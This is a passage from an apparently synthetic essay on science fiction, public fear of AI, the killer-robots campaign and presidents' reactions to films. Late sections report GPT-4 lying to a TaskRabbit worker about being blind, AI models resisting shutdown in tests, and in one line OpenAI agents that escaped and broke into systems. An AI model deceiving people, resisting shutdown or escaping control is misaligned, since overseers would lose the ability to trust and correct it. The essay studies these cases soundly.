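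*Robot and Frank* is a friendly film, and the researchers accept that a story about a dangerous invention might have had a more negative effect. They also cite evidence that people use information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than information from realistic ones. Viewers may therefore keep part of what happens in *The Terminator* separate from their beliefs about computers.

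The evidence that a frightening story can change opinions is stronger for stories about governments. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with nearly 1,000 Americans, mostly of college age. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel elite forces children to fight to the death, and watched scenes from the film. They then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government were, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

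| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story made violence seem more acceptable but did not affect opinions of peaceful disobedience, which most people already accepted. Even after the story, the average rating of armed rebellion was much closer to "never" than to "always".

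In the first experiment, *Divergent*, another dystopian series, had similar effects. In the second, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no tyrant to overthrow, did not significantly increase support for violence. In the third, participants who read and watched real news about protests in Thailand changed their views little, although the footage included injuries and riot police. Writing for *Good Authority*, Jones and Paris conclude that the story's lesson, that ordinary people may have to fight an unjust system, matters more than its violence.

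The third experiment is weaker evidence than this summary suggests. Its *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest and armed rebellion only about five points higher than the group that saw nothing, and in an experiment of that size the difference could be due to chance. The three experiments together provide much firmer evidence.

Viewers of *The Terminator* might learn a lesson in the same way, perhaps that a machine with power over people will use it against them. But Jones and Paris measured what people think is justified rather than what they expect, and someone can come to approve of rebellion against tyrants without thinking tyranny any more likely. Their results also count against the assumption that dark stories lower trust in general. Trust in politicians was about the same with the story (39 out of 100) as without it (37).

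A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that used a film or story about an AI takeover, and Vicsek and Pinter describe the effects of such narratives on laypeople as under-researched. The closest match was *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including a vivid scenario of the near future.

### Independence and feelings

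Machines in takeover stories, such as HAL, often act on their own and also seem to have feelings, so it is hard to tell from a film which trait makes people uneasy. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated the two traits in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

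In the first experiment, half of the participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time, and that it had once done so after a cool breeze and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. The others read that Corion could not turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. Both groups then rated statements about AI in general, such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations. The group that read about the independent Corion rated AI about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

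Corion had done nothing threatening, so a machine can make people slightly more worried about AI without attacking anyone. The difference in worry was small, even though the descriptions contrasted so strongly that participants rated the independent Corion's autonomy at 75 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the other Corion's at 12.

The second experiment varied Corion's feelings instead. Half of the participants read that Corion had felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the others read that it had felt nothing. Reading about the pleasure raised perceived harm by a similar amount, 0.32 standard deviations. But it also made people think Corion was much more autonomous, although the text did not call it independent.

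The last two experiments told every participant both whether Corion was independent and whether it had feelings. Independence still raised perceived harm, but feelings no longer did. Most likely, the Corion with feelings had worried people in the second experiment because they assumed it would also act on its own. Pauketat and colleagues mention another possibility, that ChatGPT had changed the news about AI by the time of the third experiment.

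These results fit the researchers' use of HAL to teach that a machine can be dangerous without hating or fearing anyone. They do not show that people learned this from films. Someone who had never seen a film could work out that a machine that changes its own task is harder to control than one that waits for instructions.

The effect also shrank, from 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment to about 0.24 in the third and 0.11 in the fourth, which was the largest experiment. Independence did not make people more likely to support bans on advanced AI in any of these three experiments. A description can apparently make people a little more worried without changing what they want governments to do.

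### What a single exposure can miss

The next table compares the main effects in standard deviations. All except 0.17 and 0.28 are conversions from published results, and the figure for *The Hunger Games* is rough.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Hopeful or frightening text | Support for AI | 0.17 |
| Appel and colleagues | Robot film or another film | Clear idea of care robots | 1.2 |
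| Appel and colleagues | Robot film or another film | Willingness to use them | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Jones and Paris | *The Hunger Games* or nothing | Acceptance of armed rebellion | 0.3 |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Independent or dependent AI | Belief that AI is harmful | 0.11 to 0.28 |

The only large effect was on how clearly people could picture a robot. The effects on attitudes were all small, and the label and the pictures had no detectable effect on their own. These experiments measure only what one more exposure adds to years of familiarity with stories about AI and robots, so they don't show that such stories hardly influence the fear of AI.

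Suppose that the first takeover film Marta, the bookkeeper, sees raises her worry about AI by eight points on a 100-point scale, and that each later film adds half as much as the one before. Six films would raise her worry by almost 16 points. If a researcher then showed her a seventh, it would add only about a tenth of a point. The researcher would find almost no effect, even though the earlier films had made Marta much more worried.

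Some evidence suggests that people change their views less on familiar subjects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates of the danger less after a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of imagined scenarios about distant policy risks, found a similar pattern. The closer a risk felt to people, the more their attitudes differed, and this link was stronger for satellites than for science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Neither study was about films, and the second finding is an association.

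*The Hunger Games* is a closer comparison, and it does not fit this pattern. Jones and Paris found no sign that people who already knew the series responded less than newcomers, though the margin of error was wide. If a familiar story can still move people, part of its effect may come from having it fresh in mind. That part could fade within days, and measuring responses straight after the film would then overstate its lasting influence. The follow-up by Appel and colleagues shows that a clearer idea of robots can last for two weeks, but they found no change in willingness, so their study cannot show whether such a change would last.

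Researchers could learn more by showing people an AI takeover film shortly before its release. They could randomly assign participants to watch either that film or another new one, then ask both groups about AI the next day and again some months later. Many participants would already know *The Terminator*, so the researchers would also need to recruit people, such as teenagers, who had seen few takeover films, and check whether the new one affected them more.

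## Science fiction in arms control and government decisions

Even if films frighten voters, governments may not act on that fear. The campaign against autonomous weapons is the case where researchers can most closely study whether they do, because Charli Carpenter interviewed its leaders and attended its meetings in its early years.

### The campaign to stop killer robots

A small group of academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The issue attracted little attention until November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* and called for a treaty to ban such weapons. Human Rights Watch and several other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. News photographers took pictures of a mock killer robot outside Parliament.

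Diplomats say "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which means little to most people. "Killer robots" is easy to understand and fits in a headline. The term also distinguishes these weapons from ordinary military drones, whose pilots choose the targets from a distance. But it suggests a metal soldier, whereas a real example is Israel's Harpy, a flying bomb that searches for enemy radar and dives into it.

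Opponents of a ban, such as the Forbes writer who complained of a scare tactic, thought the campaigners were exploiting that association. The accusation matters legally because of the Martens Clause, first included in the Hague Conventions of 1899. The clause refers states to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" when no treaty covers a weapon. The campaigners argue that widespread public concern therefore counts against autonomous weapons. Their opponents reply, according to Good Authority, that public opinion is too fickle and too easily manipulated to be a guide. If the campaigners had created the concern by using a phrase from films, it would be weak evidence of the public conscience.

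Some experts on these weapons suspect that films did play a part. ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an essay from an Estonian defence institute, quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wondering whether people would fear them at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Scharre left the question open, but the essay calls science fiction's influence on the public mostly negative. Its evidence is largely personal experience, such as conversations about drones in which somebody always mentions the Terminator. It also repeats a naval scholar's remark that no press article about AI in warfare can do without *WarGames*, *The Terminator* or *Star Trek*. That is probably an exaggeration, since Obozintsev found few references to fictional machines, although those to *The Terminator* were mostly in stories about weapons.

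Officials who are not campaigning for anything also refer to the same films. ICDS quotes the head of Britain's air force, who said that "a Terminator 2-type world" in which machines make their own decisions was "undoubtedly coming". President Obama admitted to dreaming about sending Iron Man on counterterrorism missions.

### What Carpenter saw at the meetings

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and observed its main events, and found that films made it easier for professional groups that distrusted one another to talk. An air force lawyer and a disarmament activist may disagree about almost every point of the law of war, but both know Skynet from the *Terminator* films and can use it to establish whether they are discussing a machine that exists, one that an army might buy in ten years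 or one that nobody knows how to build.

The campaigners also used films to get publicity. Carpenter cites a February 2014 article by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", which was published when a remake of *RoboCop* was in cinemas. That May, days before the first United Nations (UN) meeting on the weapons, Wareham wrote another called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The *Wall Street Journal* announced the meeting as "Judgment Day for Killer Robots", after the subtitle of the second Terminator film.

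But Carpenter also found that an association with fiction could hold a cause back, because organisations that depend on their credibility do not want to appear to be campaigning against a film. The campaign's early history fits this finding. The academics had their committee in 2009, but no major human rights organisation published a report until three years later. Embarrassment may explain some of the delay, but disarmament groups were also busy with a new treaty on cluster bombs, and it is hard to interest people in victims who do not exist yet. ICDS describes similar embarrassment among military researchers, who were long "squeamish" about admitting that they liked science fiction.

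Nobody can test how much the films mattered by rerunning the campaign under a less dramatic name. The people Carpenter interviewed also had a reason to play down the films' influence, because their opponents were accusing them of relying on it.

### What changes people's minds about the weapons

In Carpenter's survey experiments, the words "killer robots" made no detectable difference to opinion. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, looked for considerations that do affect opinion, starting with three common arguments for a ban: that machines will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be responsible when they do, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity.

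In June 2022, 999 American adults read an invented story about a UN-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the story, a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use one of two drones. One has a human pilot who chooses the target remotely, and the other has a computer program that chooses by itself. Everyone read that the strike might kill civilians by mistake, but what else they read about that risk varied at random. They then chose which drone the commander should use.

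| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | about 13% |
| The piloted drone carries a somewhat higher risk | about 61% |
| The piloted drone carries a much higher risk | about 66% |

Only the first percentage comes directly from the article. The others were converted from its published odds ratios, so they are approximate. The small difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

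A modest advantage in accuracy was enough to raise support for the weapons from a small minority to a majority. This is hard to explain if people reject the weapons because they expect a robot uprising, since greater accuracy would make a machine with its own goals more dangerous. The participants seemed instead to judge the weapons by how well they would perform.

Films about malfunctioning robots could still be the reason people expect autonomous drones to make mistakes. Rosendorf and colleagues asked another 300 Americans to guess how likely each drone was to misidentify its target, without giving them any data. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Ordinary experience with software could also explain these guesses, as could real accidents, such as those in which the highly automated Patriot missile system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy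 missiles.

About a third of the last group still chose the human pilot, even though they had read that this would put civilians at much greater risk. People who guessed that the two drones were equally accurate also tended to prefer the pilot. Some of the resistance seems to be a matter of principle. One participant wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands".

The experiment also made participants choose between two drones, with no option to send neither, so the 61% who chose the autonomous one did not necessarily favour autonomous weapons.

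Accountability affected people's choice of drone less than campaigners might expect. Another group read that both drones carried the same risk and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. They chose the autonomous drone about as often as people who had read only about the equal risk. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Rosendorf and colleagues accept that a sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone.

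The evidence on dignity is harder to interpret. A month after the experiment, 836 of the original participants rated how much they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged an imaginary machine for carrying out executions in prisons. Those who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But someone who thinks that only humans should kill humans has already rejected autonomous weapons, so part of this association is true almost by definition. When people in the separate survey compared the drones directly, 71% saw no difference in dignity, although 41% thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing.

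In a 2020 international Ipsos poll cited by Rosendorf and colleagues, opponents of autonomous weapons chose their reasons from a list. 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line, and 42% were worried about technical failures. In the experiment, however, information about errors had by far the largest effect. The two results are compatible, because a person can sincerely believe that machines should not kill and still accept their use if the alternative is more dead villagers. Some respondents may also have chosen the moral objection because it seemed more respectable.

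In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended the research to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States, with an experiment reported in February 2026. To test whether earlier studies had exaggerated support for autonomous weapons by using terrorists as the target, they had some participants read about a terrorist group and others about an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the enemy's identity made no significant difference, and information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Chinese participants were more supportive overall. Possible reasons include friendlier stories about robots and trust in the government that would own the weapons, but the experiment was not designed to separate them.

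### Horowitz and Carpenter on the public conscience

If a few words about accuracy can change so many answers, it is unclear what it means to say that the public opposes these weapons. Carpenter and Michael Horowitz had argued about this in 2016. In Horowitz's survey, 48% of people who received no extra information opposed the weapons and 38% supported them, which broadly confirmed Carpenter's earlier result. Support was higher among people who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early to argue" that the weapons violate the public conscience.

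Carpenter answered that the experiment had not measured conscience. The Martens Clause exists to set moral limits on what is militarily useful, but Horowitz had told people the weapons were useful before asking their opinion. She compared this to polls on torture that describe a ticking bomb and assume torture will find it. More people say yes to such a question, but that hardly shows they find torture acceptable. Carpenter also complained that the experiment included only the weapons' possible advantages, and that no participants had read about robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians.

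Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience directly. He had left out weapons that perform worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he was interested in whether favorable information about the weapons could weaken that opposition. He also criticized the supposedly neutral question, because a pacifist would reject autonomous weapons for being weapons, and the answer would look like an objection to autonomy. He added that the public would not face the question in neutral terms anyway, since a government that wants the weapons will say that they save soldiers' lives.

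A neutral survey question shows what people think now, and an experiment shows how well that opinion might survive an argument. Campaigners who cite a poll as evidence of the public conscience need both results, because an opinion that people abandon after one sentence of argument is a weak basis for a treaty.

The 2023 experiment answers part of Carpenter's objection. Its participants changed their minds for the sake of civilians, not for military advantage, so they were still making a moral judgment. But the experiment never described an autonomous drone that was *more* likely to kill civilians than a piloted one, so Carpenter's complaint about one-sided information applies to it too. The results also depend on people believing the figures, and in a real debate the army and the campaigners would each present their own.

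If public opinion is easy to move, frightening films could have moved it, but a reassuring general could also move it back. Critics who allege scaremongering therefore cannot consistently treat the public's fear as a product of manipulation and its later approval as a considered judgement.

### Thirteen years of diplomacy

The campaign quickly got its subject onto the diplomatic agenda. Before the end of 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss it. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016. Progress then almost stopped, because the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

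António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva that November. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words.

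The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement but admitted that it could be seen positively or negatively. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, complained of a "watered-down mandate".

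Both news reports have "killer robots" in their headlines, so the campaigners' choice of name has clearly caught on with journalists. There is much less evidence that it affected decisions in Geneva. Reuters describes the opponents of binding rules as big arms producers, and a country's interest in building the weapons explains its position better than science fiction does, since diplomats from Brazil and the United States have presumably seen the same films. Supporters of a treaty could also point to real wars, as Reuters mentions growing alarm about the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

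### Reagan and *WarGames*

A film might have more influence when a single powerful person watches it. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened in American cinemas. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into the computer that controls the country's nuclear missiles and almost starts a world war.

The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwarfare. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, Reagan put his notes aside and described the film's plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145,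 a directive on the security of the government's computers and communications.

The order of events supports Kaplan's account, since the film prompted a specific question that an official then had to answer. But fifteen months passed between the question and the directive, and there were other causes. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into computers that shared a network, and parts of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency were already worried. In the summer of 1983, a group of young people from Milwaukee turned out to have broken into dozens of real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

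Ware had also advised the film's writers, who wanted to know whether their plot was possible. The film therefore gave the president an expert's warning rather than a fantasy, sixteen years late but in a form he was willing to watch.

Kaplan relied heavily on interviews with former officials who were recalling events from three decades earlier, and good anecdotes tend to be embellished as they are retold. Lou Cannon's 1991 biography separately supports the account of Reagan's fascination with the film, and also describes him telling members of Congress about it. The link between the film and the directive depends more on Kaplan's account.

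*WarGames* depicts both a stranger getting into a military computer and a computer that cannot tell a game from a war. Reagan's directive dealt only with the first danger. It is evidence that a film can draw a president's attention to hackers, but not that *WarGames* made Reagan afraid of autonomous machines.

ICDS attributes an even larger decision to science fiction. It states, without offering evidence, that writers who advised Reagan inspired the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme nicknamed "Star Wars". Some science-fiction writers did belong to a group that promoted missile defence, but so did engineers and retired officers, and the physicist Edward Teller had personally lobbied Reagan for it. Even if the novelists' advice was decisive, that would not show that a story influenced the decision.

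### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The evidence that a film influenced President Joe Biden is weaker. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Associated Press reported that day that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening scenes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not been concerned about AI before, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

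Biden's staff had been working on AI for many months when the film reached American cinemas on 12 July 2023. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022. Biden joined a meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023, and met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order. The Associated Press gave no date for the screening, so Biden may have seen the film after much of the work was done.

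According to Reed, Biden had also been impressed or alarmed by fake images of himself and his dog, and by hearing how software can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. These match the order's provisions at least as well as the film does. The order asked for guidance on labelling AI-generated content, dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, and required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

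The order does recall the Entity in one detail, since its definition of such models includes those that could evade human control through deception. But researchers had been warning about that for years, and officials who had met them could have learned of it without the film.

Reed told the story as an official presenting the order to the press on the day it was signed. He was in the room, so he is a good witness that Biden saw the film. But he also had an interest in a friendly anecdote about an attentive president, and his remark was probably half a joke. Even if he meant it literally, he said that Biden was already worried and became more so, and he did not credit the film with any part of the order.

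## How expert warnings are received

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to take the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The warning resembles the plot of *The Terminator*, though the statement doesn't mention any film. Some people think the resemblance is a reason to discount such warnings, while others think it leads the public to dismiss a sound one. A few think experts should simply acknowledge the resemblance.

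### Warnings as fiction or religion

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter begins with a story that made a studio audience gasp when the historian Yuval Noah Harari told it on American television in 2024. Researchers were testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. As Harari told it, GPT-4 went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

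Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" because the researchers had steered the model towards TaskRabbit. Gefter argues that tales of machines that want to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. The correction matters because a machine that plans a deception by itself is more alarming than one that people send to hire a stranger. But GPT-4 did write the false excuse that the worker believed.

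The historian Jill Lepore complained to Scientific American that technology leaders read a lot of science fiction but read it badly. She agreed with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences is a good description of a company without restraints.

Other critics call the warnings fearmongering or compare them to religion. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for discussion of actual risks instead. It also quotes a *Washington Post* article whose sources thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, a commentary named after an Arthur C. Clarke story about a telephone network that becomes conscious, describes the dispute between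 AI's enthusiasts and its "doomsters" as essentially sectarian. It says both sides expect language models to gain god-like powers but disagree about whether a golden age or extermination will follow.

A researcher who warns of danger, like a geologist who warns of an eruption, may have evidence that others can check. Critics who call the researcher a prophet imply that the audience has to take the warning on trust. But a warning from either a prophet or an engineer may look false afterwards if people act on it. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people change their ways, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious. Programmers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. After years of repairs, little went wrong, and many people decided that the warning had been exaggerated.

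Some critics focus on who benefits. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AI that could do any intellectual task a person can as a "sociotechnical fiction", something imagined that people don't recognise as fiction because it comes from scientists and engineers. On this view, visions of such AI attract investment and let private companies present themselves as guardians of humanity's future.

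The investor Marc Andreessen uses the comparison with fiction for the opposite purpose. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses three texts, including his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and finds that he dismisses cautious critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and associates their views with Frankenstein and the Terminator. One side complains that frightening stories help the industry, and the other that they hold it back. Warnings could conceivably do both, but neither effect would show whether AI is dangerous.

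Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a milder complaint. Most thought that the dominant stories about AI came from the imagination of science-fiction authors. One said that the books of Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain wonderful stories, which makes their subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. This criticism is about how much attention a vivid risk gets, and someone could accept it and still think the risk is real.

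### When the likeness discredits a warning

Many people who take the danger seriously regret its resemblance to science fiction. In March 2021, Matthew Yglesias played a clip from the second Terminator film on a podcast and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat was real. Piper answered that the risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator* and that "all this crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on it. Listeners who imagine robots that come to hate humanity and arrive with guns will think the whole subject is ridiculous. In a 2018 interview, the writer Sam Harris called this idea a "cartoon fear", and Eliezer Yudkowsky said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with the Terminator.

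The Budapest students who could describe a takeover vividly, but expected it in a century or two at the earliest, seem to support Piper. A listener could also dismiss a warning for reasons unrelated to films. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public about AI, list several in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). People avoid thinking about death, struggle to connect human extinction with their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth, in which something that doubles every year becomes about a thousand times larger in ten years. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction would be little more persuasive even without pictures of the Terminator in newspapers.

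People may also distrust the experts themselves. In a national panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025, people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. This could make a warning less persuasive or more so, since someone who considers AI scientists reckless may not want their advice but will readily believe that their work is dangerous.

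### Admitting the likeness

A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thinks that Piper should have answered yes. Leaving out the time travel, the threat in *The Terminator* is the one that worried researchers have in mind. Film-makers and researchers start from the same two premises:

1. People may eventually create AI that is more powerful than they are.
2. That AI may not share their goals.

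On this account, the two stories are alike because their premises are plausible, so the likeness is not evidence that researchers took their ideas from films. Skluug also points out that Piper and Harris were objecting to the idea that machines hate humans, which is absent from the first two *Terminator* films, where Skynet attacks to protect itself. The objection fits *The Matrix* better, because an agent of the machines in that film describes humanity as a plague.

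Skluug accepts that Terminator is a poor guide in other ways. Its humans and machines are fairly evenly matched, probably because the story needs the humans to have a chance. People would have no hope of defeating an AI far more intelligent than they are, so an honest expert might have to call the danger "worse than Terminator". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has also described slower disasters that look less like the film.

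The case for admitting that the danger from AI resembles *The Terminator* is partly about honesty and partly about tactics. Skluug thinks experts deny the likeness mainly because they don't want to sound silly, and that this is the wrong reason to say anything. The denial may also fail, because a listener who is told the danger is nothing like the film and then hears a description of machines killing everyone will wonder what the expert is hiding.

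Skluug cites asteroids as a precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord has recalled that after a comet struck Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and asteroid defence won support from both American parties. But politicians had seen a real impact through telescopes before the films came out, so it is hard to tell how much the films contributed. Ord was not optimistic that other risks could gain support in the same way.

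Skluug's explanation of why the plot is popular also gives film-makers too much credit. Vampires are popular too, and nobody thinks this is because they are plausible. The two premises therefore need support other than the plot's popularity. Both are also only about what may happen. A person can accept them and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, so they are a reason to investigate the danger rather than an estimate of it.

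### What the origin of a belief can show

Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, even though a dream is no evidence about molecules. Similarly, a researcher might first think of runaway AI while reading a novel as a teenager and later find good reasons for the idea.

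Critics can examine the reasons behind expert warnings directly. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examines two well-known warnings from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi finds the same sequence in both, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people and then turns out to have goals that are fatal to them. A critic who refutes any of these steps has answered the warning, regardless of whether its authors like science fiction.

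The origin of someone's belief matters when the belief itself is meant to be the evidence. Suppose Marta, a bookkeeper, thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9.

- Her neighbour is afraid of it, but only because of a film. He would be just as afraid if the system were safe, so his fear tells her nothing and she should stay at 10%. A hundred neighbours who saw the same film would not change this.
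- An engineer who tests such systems is also worried. She raises the alarm about 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, so her alarm is four times as likely if the system is dangerous. The odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%.
- Now suppose that the engineer's love of science fiction makes her jumpy, and that she raises the alarm about 40% of safe systems. Her alarm is then only twice as likely if the system is dangerous. The odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%.

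A fear based only on fiction is evidence of neither danger nor safety. If fiction is only one influence on an expert, the expert's warning still deserves some weight, though less than it otherwise would.

Marta needs this reasoning because she cannot check the engineer's tests. Someone who can read the test results should judge those and ignore what the engineer has read. Most of the public is in Marta's position, so they can reasonably ask how experts came to their views. They should ask optimists the same question. An optimist's belief that AI will cure every disease might come from *Star Trek* or from having invested in AI.

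Psychology offers an explanation for this fear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theory that people are too quick to detect agents, meaning things that act on purpose. Our ancestors lost little by mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator, but the opposite mistake could kill them. People may therefore see intentions in a chatbot that has none, and decades of science fiction reinforce the habit. The theory is a good reason to distrust a first impression that a machine is plotting something. But it also explains why a possible danger can be worth investigating, even at the risk of a false alarm, if missing a real one would be disastrous.

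### Models that repeat the stories

Sceptics can argue that fiction shapes the behaviour of the machines as well as people's fears of them. Just as the chatbot Sydney may have picked up its talk of freedom from stories in its training text, a model may resist being switched off because computers in stories do. A test in which a model learns that its operators plan to shut it down resembles *2001*, and the most likely continuation is that the computer fights back. The model's resistance might then reflect imitation of the genre rather than any wish to survive. Warnings about AI could make such resistance more likely, since they also end up in the training text.

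Users may contribute too, because the stories they know can influence how they use AI and therefore how it performs, as Scientific American points out. For example, someone who expects a sinister machine may ask leading questions that produce sinister answers.

This is a serious objection to reading motives into a model's words, but a weaker one to worrying about its actions. A model with access to a company's computers could do harm by locking out its operators, even if it were only copying HAL.

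How to prevent a model from resisting shutdown depends on why it resists. If it is copying stories, it should resist most often when the situation resembles a story, and less often when the same conflict arises during routine work such as processing invoices. Developers could also reduce this kind of resistance by changing the training text. If the model resists because staying switched on helps it finish its task, neither a routine setting nor different training text should make much difference.

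Some evidence about AI's behaviour does not depend on fiction. After a break-in like the one by OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026, for example, investigators can find out which systems the agents entered and what they changed there.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract the public from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of this argument into two steps, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then draws attention away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and companies worry a great deal about present harms that could damage their brands.

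Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI as an existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

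Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, those who read about it should have rated these harms lower. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The last experiment, in June, repeated questions from the first two.

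| Rating | First or second experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

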